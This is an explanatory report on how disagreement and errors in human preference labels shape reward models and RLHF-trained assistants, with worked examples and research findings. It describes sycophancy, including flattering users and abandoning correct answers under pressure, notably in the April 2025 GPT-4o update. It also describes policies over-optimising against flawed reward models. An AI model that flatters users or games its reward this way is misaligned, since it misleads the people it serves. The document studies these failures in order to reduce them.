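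In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) directly compared ways of handling disagreement. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale. Each reply had about three ratings, and the ratings differed for 85% of replies. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained seven models on each version, and measured how far toxicity fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

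| Method | Labels per reply | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | about 3 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1 | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 1 | 0.158 |
| Take one person's rating | 1 | 0.146 |
| Keep only replies with full agreement | 1, for about 15% of replies | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than majority vote, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The result for averaging (second row) complicates that conclusion, because averaging also replaces several ratings with one number, yet it did almost as well as keeping them all. Majority vote may have done badly because the researchers broke ties at random. Three people using a five-point scale can easily give three different ratings, so the "majority" was often one person's opinion. Requiring full agreement did worst, but it also left far fewer examples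 to learn from.

An AI model scored the toxicity of the results, and its scores matched those of human experts 85% of the time on 50 replies. The experiment is good evidence against discarding contested items, but weaker evidence that a model must learn the whole distribution.

Some researchers want the model's answers to match the distribution of human views. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) applies this approach to survey-like questions about values. If 70% of people hold one view and 30% another, the model's answers would reflect those proportions. This suits a model that describes public opinion, but it would work poorly for a customer's question about how long the refund period lasts, which has one correct answer.

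### Modelling individuals and groups

A developer can also model each annotator separately and decide later whose judgement should count. This works only if each person's judgements follow a stable pattern. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a program could tell which of four annotators had written a label and its explanation. The program was right 57.3% of the time from one example, against 25% by chance, and 96.4% of the time when the researchers averaged 50 examples from the same person. Some of this accuracy came from writing style, such as sentence length, so the result does not prove that each person's values are stable. It does suggest that a developer needs dozens of judgements from someone before modelling them individually, and most customers will never give that many.

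Modelling the preferences of groups takes less data per person than modelling those of individuals. A developer can fit one reward model for each group and then choose how to balance them. Xu and colleagues point to MaxMin-RLHF, a method that trains the policy for whichever group it serves worst. If 70% of a shop's customers want brief replies and 30% want sympathetic ones, and the policy serves the smaller group worse, the method trains it for that group.

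| Style of reply | Score from the 70% | Score from the 30% | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 8 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Sympathetic | 4 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Brief with one kind sentence | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

A model trained to maximize the average score would give the brief reply. One trained to maximize the score of the worst-served group would use the third style, which lowers the majority's score by two points and raises the minority's by four.

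The difficulty is choosing how to group raters. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on ratings from different groups and found small differences. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. But people within each group also disagreed, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity, so a model trained only on women's ratings would still average over most of the disagreement that separate models are meant to preserve.

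### Telling error from real disagreement

Repeat tests can rule out unstable answers, which are poor evidence of a minority view, but they don't catch people who consistently misread the guide. Asking annotators for their reasons can. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their choices, producing 1,933 labels with explanations. The same four then judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it. A label was probably a slip if the annotator rejects their own earlier reason for it. If colleagues who chose another label accept the reason, the item probably supports both readings. The procedure took 7,732 extra judgements, so the shop could use it only for a sample of disputed replies.

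A third clue is whether ratings differ between groups of annotators, since random slips should not depend on who the annotator is. Ali and colleagues tested 70 possible links between people's backgrounds and their ratings, and seven were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce three or four, but four of the seven were too strong to dismiss easily. Even a real difference between groups does not show that both are right. New employees, for example, might consistently misjudge refund replies because nobody has told them the rule.

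### Facts, safety and taste

The right way to combine labels depends on what annotators are judging. There is only one correct answer to whether a reply states the refund period correctly, so the Dawid-Skene method makes sense if annotators know the refund policy and make different mistakes. When they disagree, checking the policy is better than collecting more votes.

Safety judgements mix facts with values, and the two possible mistakes are rarely equally bad. Suppose treating a harmful reply as safe is 20 times as bad for the shop as treating a safe reply as harmful. The shop should then treat a reply as harmful whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. After one round, the reply that only Ana flagged has a 39% probability of being harmful, so it passes that threshold even though two of the three annotators called it safe. How cautious to be is a policy decision, and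 the shop should make it openly instead of leaving it to a voting rule. The annotators who judge a harm should include people from the groups most likely to suffer it.

When labelers disagree over taste, the shop should keep the individual labels and not call the minority unreliable. It can let customers choose between brief and sympathetic replies, or train the reward model on the split in labels so that it does not learn a strong preference that people do not share. For cases where the shop needs a single default, Xu and colleagues suggest following the example of courts, which issue one binding majority ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it.

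Many comparisons involve judgements of accuracy, harm and tone at once. An annotator may prefer the warm apology for its tone without noticing that it promises a refund the shop will not pay. If the shop asks about each separately, it can correct the factual error without overruling anyone's preference about tone.

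## How labelling errors reach the trained model

Some training labels will still be wrong after a developer has combined conflicting ones. Random errors reduce the margin by which the labels favour the better answer, while systematic errors can make them favour the worse one. The size of each effect can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### Random flips

Suppose random slips reverse a share e of all preference labels. If people truly prefer answer A with probability p, the data will show A winning with probability

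(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

The first term on the left counts choices of A recorded correctly, and the second counts choices of B recorded as A by mistake. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) builds its training method on this formula. With p = 0.8 and e = 0.2, A is recorded as the winner 68% of the time. It still ranks first, but its lead in the Bradley-Terry model, ln(p / (1 − p)), shrinks from about 1.39 to 0.75.

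Labelling errors shrink large leads the most. The observed probability cannot exceed 1 − e, so with 20% of labels flipped, no answer can lead by more than ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. A true lead of 3 falls to 1.22, which is 41% of its size, while a true lead of 0.2 keeps 60%. The scores therefore separate serious mistakes from moderate ones less clearly.

More labels can make up for random flips, but the number needed to establish a narrow lead grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2e)², where e is the share of labels flipped. With 20% flipped, it takes 2.8 times as many labels as with none flipped. With 40% it takes 25 times as many, and with 50% no number is enough.

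Smaller leads also weaken the policy's training, because developers penalise the policy for drifting from the starting model. In the standard solution, a lead of d multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(d/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is 1, the true lead of 1.39 multiplies those odds by 4, while the shrunken lead multiplies them by only 2.1. A developer could lower β to compensate, but this would also increase the effect of the reward model's other errors on the policy.

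### Errors that lean one way

Suppose careful annotators would choose a better, shorter reply 60% of the time. In 30% of those cases, the shop's annotators choose the longer reply because it looks more thorough. The shorter reply then wins only 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score the worse reply higher.

In this example, 18% of all labels are wrong. If these errors had been random, the short reply would have won 56% of comparisons and kept its lead. With 100 of the biased labels, the plausible range for the short reply's share is 32% to 52%, so the short reply might still be ahead. With 1,000, the range is 39% to 45%, so the longer reply wrongly appears to be ahead.

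Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia study this kind of error in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). They assume unlimited data, which removes sampling noise, and find that bias in people's choices still biases the learned reward. Training the policy can then amplify this bias but does not create it. Similarly, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that people's judgements favour longer answers and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight bias towards length in the data. A small bonus for length can have a large effect because the policy can lengthen almost every answer it writes.

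### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu tested how much random labelling error a reward model can tolerate. The data came from Anthropic's early assistant, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. Wu reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. Wu then trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on each version of the training data, repeating each run three or five times.

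The usual measure of a reward model is accuracy, or how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score. For the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It fell to chance level, a drop of 17.4 points, only with 50% reversed, when the labels contain no information about preference.

Wu also measured the signal, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. According to a curve fitted to the results, the signal halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. The flip formula predicts halving at about 15% for a true lead of 3 and 25% for a very small lead. The smaller model's result falls within that range, and the larger model's is above it. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise, but two models are too few to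 establish a trend.

Accuracy barely moves because it depends only on which answer scores higher. A lead of 1.39 and a lead of 0.75 both count as one correct ranking. Accuracy can also stay stable when changes in the rankings cancel out. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Retraining on identical labels would probably have changed some rankings too.

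Random errors also made the scores depend more on answer length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. With 50% reversed, the rank correlation between length and score was 0.39. As the labels gave weaker evidence of preference, an existing length bias had more influence on the ranking.

When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the signal nearly disappeared in both models, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. The first result is worrying because people make most of their mistakes on close calls. However, the experiment probably overstates the harm. Wu reversed every label in the group, which makes the error systematic for that kind of pair, whereas an annotator who cannot tell two answers apart will guess and be right about half the time.

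Large labelling errors can go unnoticed. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

### Why other studies found little harm

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models withstand label noise well. The researchers used labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict both the winner and the level. After they replaced 25% of the labels at random, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.4% on one benchmark and stayed at about 65% on another. With 50% replaced, accuracy was 75.7% on the first benchmark and 62.9% on the second.

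Replacing a label at random does less damage than reversing it, because only three of the seven possible replacements favour the other answer. Three favour the same answer as before, and one is a tie. Replacing 25% of the labels therefore reverses only about 11% of all labels. That rate is close to the mildest condition in Wu's experiment, where accuracy fell by less than a point.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested "systematic shift noise", which moved a label one level up or down with equal probability. Accuracy on the first benchmark stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when they shifted every label. Despite the name, these errors have no overall direction, and a one-level shift cannot turn a preference for A into a preference for B. The test therefore does not show how accuracy changes when annotators consistently favour longer answers.

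A third study, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), used far more wrong labels. It used a large reward model in place of people to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels and measured how the quality of the selected answers grew with the amount of data. In a noisy version, 33.6% of the labels favoured the answer that the large model had scored lower. Quality still grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This curve explained 95–96% of the variation in the results, compared with about 99% without noise.

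The noise in that study followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so the better answer was always more likely to win and most errors occurred when the two answers were similar in quality. The researchers also compared the shape of the growth, which can stay the same even if noise lowers quality at every amount of data.

These findings are compatible with Wu's. Random errors usually leave the better answer ahead, so accuracy falls slowly and more data still helps. The errors also shrink the gaps between scores, which the policy's training depends on. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a 10% increase in flipped labels could cut the trained model's win rate by 30%. None of the three studies of reward models tested errors that consistently favour one kind of answer.

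### Optimising against a flawed reward model

A policy can raise its score by writing better answers or by writing answers that the reward model scores too highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this can lead to over-optimisation, in which the learned score may keep rising as training continues while people's preference for the answers levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2023, using a stronger reward model in place of human judges. Answer quality, as measured by the stronger model, first rose as the policy moved away from its starting point and later declined.

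When the highest-scoring of several answers is chosen, its score tends to overstate its true quality. Suppose that each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that the errors vary as much as true quality does. The top score among 64 answers will be about 3.3 standard deviations of true quality above average, but the chosen answer's true quality will be only about 1.7 above average. The rest is error, because picking the highest score also favours answers with large errors in their favour.

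In this simple case, true quality still improves as the number of answers grows. But it can fall if more and more of the highest-scoring answers are of a kind that the reward model badly overrates. For example, the reward model for the shop's assistant could overrate long apologies with a generous promise in every paragraph if the training pairs contained nothing like them.

Wu ran such a test with the corrupted reward models. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers. A judge model trained on the original labels then scored the answer that each reward model had ranked highest. When the reward model had also been trained on the original labels, its top answer scored an average of 0.335 higher than a random answer on the judge model's scale. This gain shrank as more labels were reversed and was effectively zero at 50%.

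Yet every corrupted model's own scores rose steadily as it had more answers to choose from. This happens even with meaningless scores, since the highest of 64 random numbers is usually well above the average. A developer who watched only those scores would have mistaken the rise for real progress.

The judging model had learned from imperfect labels too. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original labels were already wrong. The test therefore measures how far the choices drifted from that model's standard, which may differ from what people want. Wu also did not train a policy on the corrupted scores. Such training could do more harm than choosing among 64 samples, because the policy can learn to produce unusual answers that rarely appear among them.

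Aouad and colleagues show how the amount of data limits useful optimisation. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality can grow no faster than the square root of either the policy's distance from its starting point or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of that logarithm by only 40%. A developer with few labels should therefore stop training earlier. In their experiments, they used the large reward model to find the point where true quality peaked. A company has no equivalent measure of true quality, so it needs fresh human judgements of the policy's answers.

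### Noise estimates for public datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many labels are wrong in five public datasets.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Items | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
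| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's early assistant) | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The estimates come from Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a model's predictions suggest a different one. Nobody checked the flagged labels against correct answers. A flag can mean that the annotator made a mistake or had unusual taste, or that the model predicted badly. The program can also miss errors that follow a pattern, because a model can learn to predict them.

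The figure for Anthropic's data almost certainly overestimates random flips. If 39% of the labels were random flips, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of the test labels, but Wu's smaller model matched about 67%. A likely reason is that the researchers treated each preferred answer as good and each rejected answer as bad, since the number of items is exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs. A rejected answer may still be good, though, and a program that examines it alone cannot detect that it lost to a better one.

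Other estimates for the same data are lower. Wu's is 10–15%, and the rough estimate of 75% accuracy for Anthropic's crowdworkers implies an error rate of about 25%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, suggests that 5–20% covers most real annotation noise. Only one of the five estimates in the table falls within that range. This uncertainty matters because many methods for handling noise require the developer to supply an error rate.

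### Correcting the loss for flipped labels

One remedy changes the penalty, or loss, that training assigns to each label. If the flip rate is e, the corrected penalty is

((1 − e) × penalty for the recorded label − e × penalty for the opposite label) / (1 − 2e)

Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. The ordinary penalty is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for one favouring B. With a flip rate e of 0.2, the corrected penalties are −0.02 and 1.65. If the true label is A, the recorded label will be A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so the average corrected penalty is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, which equals the ordinary penalty for a correct label. Over many labels, the effect of the flips therefore cancels out.

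The correction removes the bias, but training still needs more data. The two penalties now differ by 1.67 instead of 1, so each label changes the total more and the result depends more on chance. At a flip rate of 50%, the formula divides by zero. The correction can also encourage overconfidence. With e at 0.2, training keeps pushing the two scores apart at least a third as hard as uncorrected training ever would, even when the model agrees completely with the label.

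Xu and colleagues avoid this in *When Human Preferences Flip* by adjusting the reward model's prediction for the chance that a label was flipped. If the model gives A an 80% chance of being preferred and the flip rate is 20%, their method compares the labels with a prediction of 68%. Labels that look like mistakes then have little influence. At the same flip rate, a recorded label that the model gave only a 5% chance gets a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.95 in ordinary training.

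The method also estimates a separate flip rate for each pair, using the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is and the gap between their scores. If the estimate exceeds 50%, the method can treat the label as reversed. This is useful when the model has already learned the right pattern, but if the model has learned to favour long replies, the method may treat correct labels as flipped.

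Noisy labels alone are generally not enough to determine how often labels are flipped. If A wins 68% of comparisons, its true win rate could be 80% with 20% of labels flipped, 95% with 30% flipped, or 68% with none flipped. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a small set of trusted labels, which could come from expert checks or repeated labelling. The method works with single answers marked good or bad, rather than comparisons. For each answer, it estimates the probability that it would be marked bad if it were good, and marked good if it were bad. It adjusts these error rates until the corrected labels resemble the trusted labels on similar answers, then uses the rates to correct the training loss.

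Separate error rates matter because correcting with a single rate can make a one-way error worse. In the earlier example, the short reply won 42% of comparisons when it should have won 60%, and 18% of labels were wrong. Treating those errors as random flips gives a corrected share of (0.42 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.36) = 37.5%, which is further from 60% than the uncorrected figure. If the shop knows that annotators missed 30% of the short reply's wins and made no errors in the other direction, it can calculate the correct share as 0.42 / 0.7 = 60%.

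The shop can learn those rates only from people who do not share the bias, and it needs questions that have a true answer. *CleanRM* gives an example with one practical reply and one sympathetic reply, and assumes that the practical one is the true preference. A loss correction based on that assumption would count a customer's wish for sympathy as an error.

### Leaving out labels that do not fit

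Another remedy is to drop suspicious labels. Pan and colleagues' SelectiveRM, from the paper with the noise estimates, does this while training the reward model.

1. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The reward model predicts a score for every answer.
3. The method calculates the cost of matching each recorded label to each predicted score. The cost is low when the two answers have similar meanings and the label agrees with the prediction.
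4. It finds the cheapest set of matches but leaves some labels unmatched. The share it keeps is 1 minus the estimated noise rate.
5. It updates the reward model using only the matched labels, and repeats from step 2.

The matching technique is called optimal transport because it originally concerned the cheapest way to move goods. Suppose 19 annotators mark similar replies about faulty headphones as good and one marks such a reply as bad. Predictions for similar replies will mostly be "good", so the "bad" label matches them poorly and the method is likely to leave it out.

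Pan and colleagues tested the method on the three datasets with the lowest estimated noise, after flipping 20% of the training labels. The table shows the share of variation in the unaltered test labels that each method's scores explained. ILDE was the strongest competing method on this measure.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.7% | 39.5% | 64.2% |
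| ILDE | 27.5% | 45.6% | 75.2% |
| SelectiveRM | 30.8% | 46.1% | 77.2% |

SelectiveRM did much better than ordinary training but only slightly better than ILDE. Most of the benefit came from leaving labels out. A version that left labels out without comparing the answers' meanings explained 27.9%, 45.0% and 75.1%.

The researchers also used the reward models to train policies and tested them with prompts designed to produce toxic answers. An AI judge rated 26.8% of one policy's answers safe with SelectiveRM and 21.7% with ordinary training. For another policy, the figures were 82.0% and 78.4%. The gains are useful, but the policies trained for only 20 steps, which gave them little time to exploit errors in the reward model.

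SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels match the labels on similar answers better than wrong labels do. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail when errors follow a consistent pattern. Like reliability weighting, SelectiveRM can overrule the one annotator who noticed an error, as well as customers with unusual but settled tastes. The noise estimate is another risk because it determines how much data to drop. If the shop relied on an estimate of 39% when only 15% of labels were wrong, it would discard many correct labels.

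### Correcting a known bias

A developer who knows the direction of an error can act on it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes that a preference label records which answer won but not why. Its method scores answers on a rubric and learns a weight for each item from the labels, so developers can see what the labels reward. When the labels gave a positive weight to flattering the user, the researchers trained another version that gave no points for undesirable behaviours. This works only for behaviours that the rubric names and the grader can recognise.

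Removing a length bias is harder because length is sometimes useful. For the shop, a long reply may contain padding or the four steps of a warranty claim. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two methods reduced the link between length and reward but lowered overall accuracy. The methods also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. Rubrics don't necessarily solve the problem. In one set of rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for things an answer should include, and longer answers met more of those criteria.

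The shop can first check whether its annotators are biased towards longer replies. It could ask staff who know the refund rule to judge a sample of pairs in which one reply is much longer, then compare their choices with the annotators'. If staff would choose the shorter reply 60% of the time and annotators 42%, the shop would need about 120 judgements from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

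## How flawed feedback shows up in products

Flawed feedback probably helped to change the behaviour of a product with hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. An assistant should agree with a customer who correctly says that the shop replaces faulty headphones for two years, but a sycophantic assistant would also agree with a customer who wrongly says that the refund period is sixty days.

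### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, released within days, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave the details on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memories of past conversations and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

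Giving clicks more weight in the reward could make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose the primary signal scores the honest reply 1 point higher, while the click signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. The honest reply leads by 0.4 points if clicks make up 20% of the total reward, but the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points if they make up 40%.

OpenAI's checks before release gave conflicting results. The model generally did well in offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which compares a small group's reactions to a new version with other users' reactions to the old one. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which no release test measured directly. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive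 user reactions and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

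OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It said problems such as deception or unreliability could now block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It would also add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The timing is strong evidence that the update caused the behaviour, but it does not show which part was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account compares versions trained with and without the click signal. The memory feature is another possible cause, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases.

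### How a taste for agreement becomes sycophancy

Even sincere feedback can make a model sycophantic. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a more accurate one, and training passes this preference on to the model, just as it does a preference for long answers.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that the increase in sycophancy also depends on how often the starting model agrees. With a drift penalty of strength 1, a one-point reward advantage for agreeing multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7. A model that agrees with false claims 20% of the time would rise to 40%, while one that starts at 1% would rise only to 2.7%. The paper proposes subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop sycophancy from rising during training. This requires a way to recognise false claims, or the reward penalty will also discourage the assistant from confirming true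 ones.

A user study from November 2026 supports the idea that people can rate a more accurate assistant lower. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. They told one version to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

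About 400 people then each used one of the four versions, either to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The final emails were of similar quality in all four groups. A company that chose between these versions by user satisfaction would reject the most accurate one without getting better emails.

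However, the participants may have been reacting to manner rather than accuracy. The accuracy-first version had instructions to point out flaws in people's reasoning, and the policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, had no correct answers. The sycophantic versions also scored no higher for approval than the ordinary one.

### Evidence from preference data

Early studies disagreed about whether human feedback causes sycophancy. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large models already agreed with users' opinions before RLHF, and that RLHF neither strengthened nor weakened this tendency. Sharma and colleagues later reported that people judging Anthropic's preference data tended to favour answers that matched the user's beliefs (summarised in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026).

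*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined the same Anthropic data and two other datasets of human choices. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user. In a check on 299 examples, the grader's judgment of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority's 92% of the time.

| Dataset | People who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less |
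|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People chose the more agreeable of two answers about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Some of this preference is reasonable, because it also appeared when the user's claim was true. The datasets differed most on false claims about morality or relationships. For these claims in Chatbot Arena, the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer was 23.4 percentage points higher than the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, it was 2.3 points lower.

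Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people generally reward flattery. Their results suggest that who judges the answers and what the task asks of them both matter. But they did not train models on the labels, and training can amplify even a slight bias in the labels, as happens with answer length.

### Other sources of sycophancy

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families on multiple-choice questions, including versions saved before and after post-training. They measured two behaviours:

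- To test deference, they put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question and measured how far it shifted the probabilities of the possible answers.
- To test caving in, they let the model answer, objected without giving a reason, and checked whether it dropped a correct answer.

Every model deferred to claims before post-training, and gave more weight to claims from a professor than to those from someone described as unreliable. Caving in was largely absent at that stage but appeared in every post-trained version. Two of those versions were trained only on example answers, so caving in can arise without training on preference labels. The examples could still have passed on habits from people or models that had learned to please. All the models were fairly small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

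Post-training made the models favour their own answers more strongly. A model can therefore change its answer less often after post-training even if a user's claim influences it just as much. This may explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies.

Sycophancy can also depend on what a product adds to a conversation. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph description of the user before a question containing a doubtful claim, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. A description of a different person had little effect. The researchers did not retrain the models, so new feedback cannot explain the rise, although earlier training may have made the models susceptible. OpenAI's memory feature may therefore have contributed to the GPT-4o problem.

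Criteria written by AI can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using scores from an AI judge, which followed rubrics written by another model. One rubric for "supportiveness" rewarded answers that validated the user's views. After training on rubrics that emphasised 20 such values, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for rubrics that emphasised the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to produce the effect, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is.

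### How far newer models have improved

Some recent models rarely agree inappropriately. Without a description of the user, the 14 models did so at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding the description raised the rate by only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 points for the older and smaller GPT-4o Mini. Size seems to help, since *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that larger models in two families resisted pressure on medical questions much better than smaller ones.

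Targeted training can also reduce sycophancy. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship advice, after the company prepared training data for such conversations. The improvement carried over to other topics. In the same study, quoted by Willison (2026), sycophancy appeared in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. An automatic classifier judged the conversations, so the figures depend on how well it distinguishes sympathy from flattery.

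The problem persists in some newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini. But Naveed and Fain's instructions raised that model's accuracy under pressure by 22 percentage points without retraining, so without them it was abandoning correct answers that it could have kept.

### Length, confidence and goblins

Developers have begun to correct for length when they test their products. Because longer answers tend to meet more rubric criteria, a model can raise its HealthBench score by writing more. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the August update to ChatGPT, the company deducts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and gives shorter answers a matching bonus. The new GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,514 characters to GPT-5.5 Instant's 1,922 and scored higher even before the adjustment (52.1 to 50.9), so extra length did not produce the improvement. These figures do not show whether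 human feedback made earlier models wordy.

The evidence linking human feedback to a confident tone is weaker. Yao and colleagues cite several studies in which post-trained models were more confident than accurate. People may reward answers that sound certain, but a model could also learn to sound certain from tests that give no credit for admitting doubt. None of the evidence distinguishes between these two causes.

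OpenAI's models had a stranger habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, which *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) links more clearly to a reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses, but those responses contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without words for creatures. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit of mentioning creatures also spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the data used to train GPT-5.5, a model that never offered the personality. Some model-written answers had probably become examples for later training, so the habit could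 continue after the original reward was gone.

This comparison is more direct evidence of a flawed reward than the evidence in the GPT-4o case. However, OpenAI does not say whether people or an AI judge supplied the Nerdy scores, so the goblins are not necessarily evidence of flawed human feedback.

### Clicks as labels

Users who click to give feedback know what they wanted to ask, whereas hired annotators often have to guess. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider users the best judges of answers to their own questions, but note that users have no incentive to choose carefully. The usual quality checks are also hard to apply, because a company cannot choose what users ask or require them to judge the same answers again.

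Most users never click a feedback button, and those who do may be unusual. Suppose a shop has 10,000 customers and 80% are satisfied. If 1% of satisfied customers and 5% of dissatisfied ones click a button, the shop receives 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, so only 44% of its feedback is positive. If a warmer tone then makes satisfied customers twice as likely to click, the positive share rises to 62%, even though the number of satisfied customers hasn't changed.

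A click can also reflect something other than the quality of the answer. A shop's customer may click thumbs-down because the refund rule is disappointing, or because their headphones broke on a bad day. Another may click thumbs-up after being falsely promised a refund, then learn a week later that the shop will not pay. The shop could look at what happened next, such as whether the customer had to write again, before treating a thumbs-up as praise.

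Showing two answers side by side removes some of this distortion, because the same person judges both in the same mood. It does not help when a customer who does not know the refund rule picks the answer that promises more.

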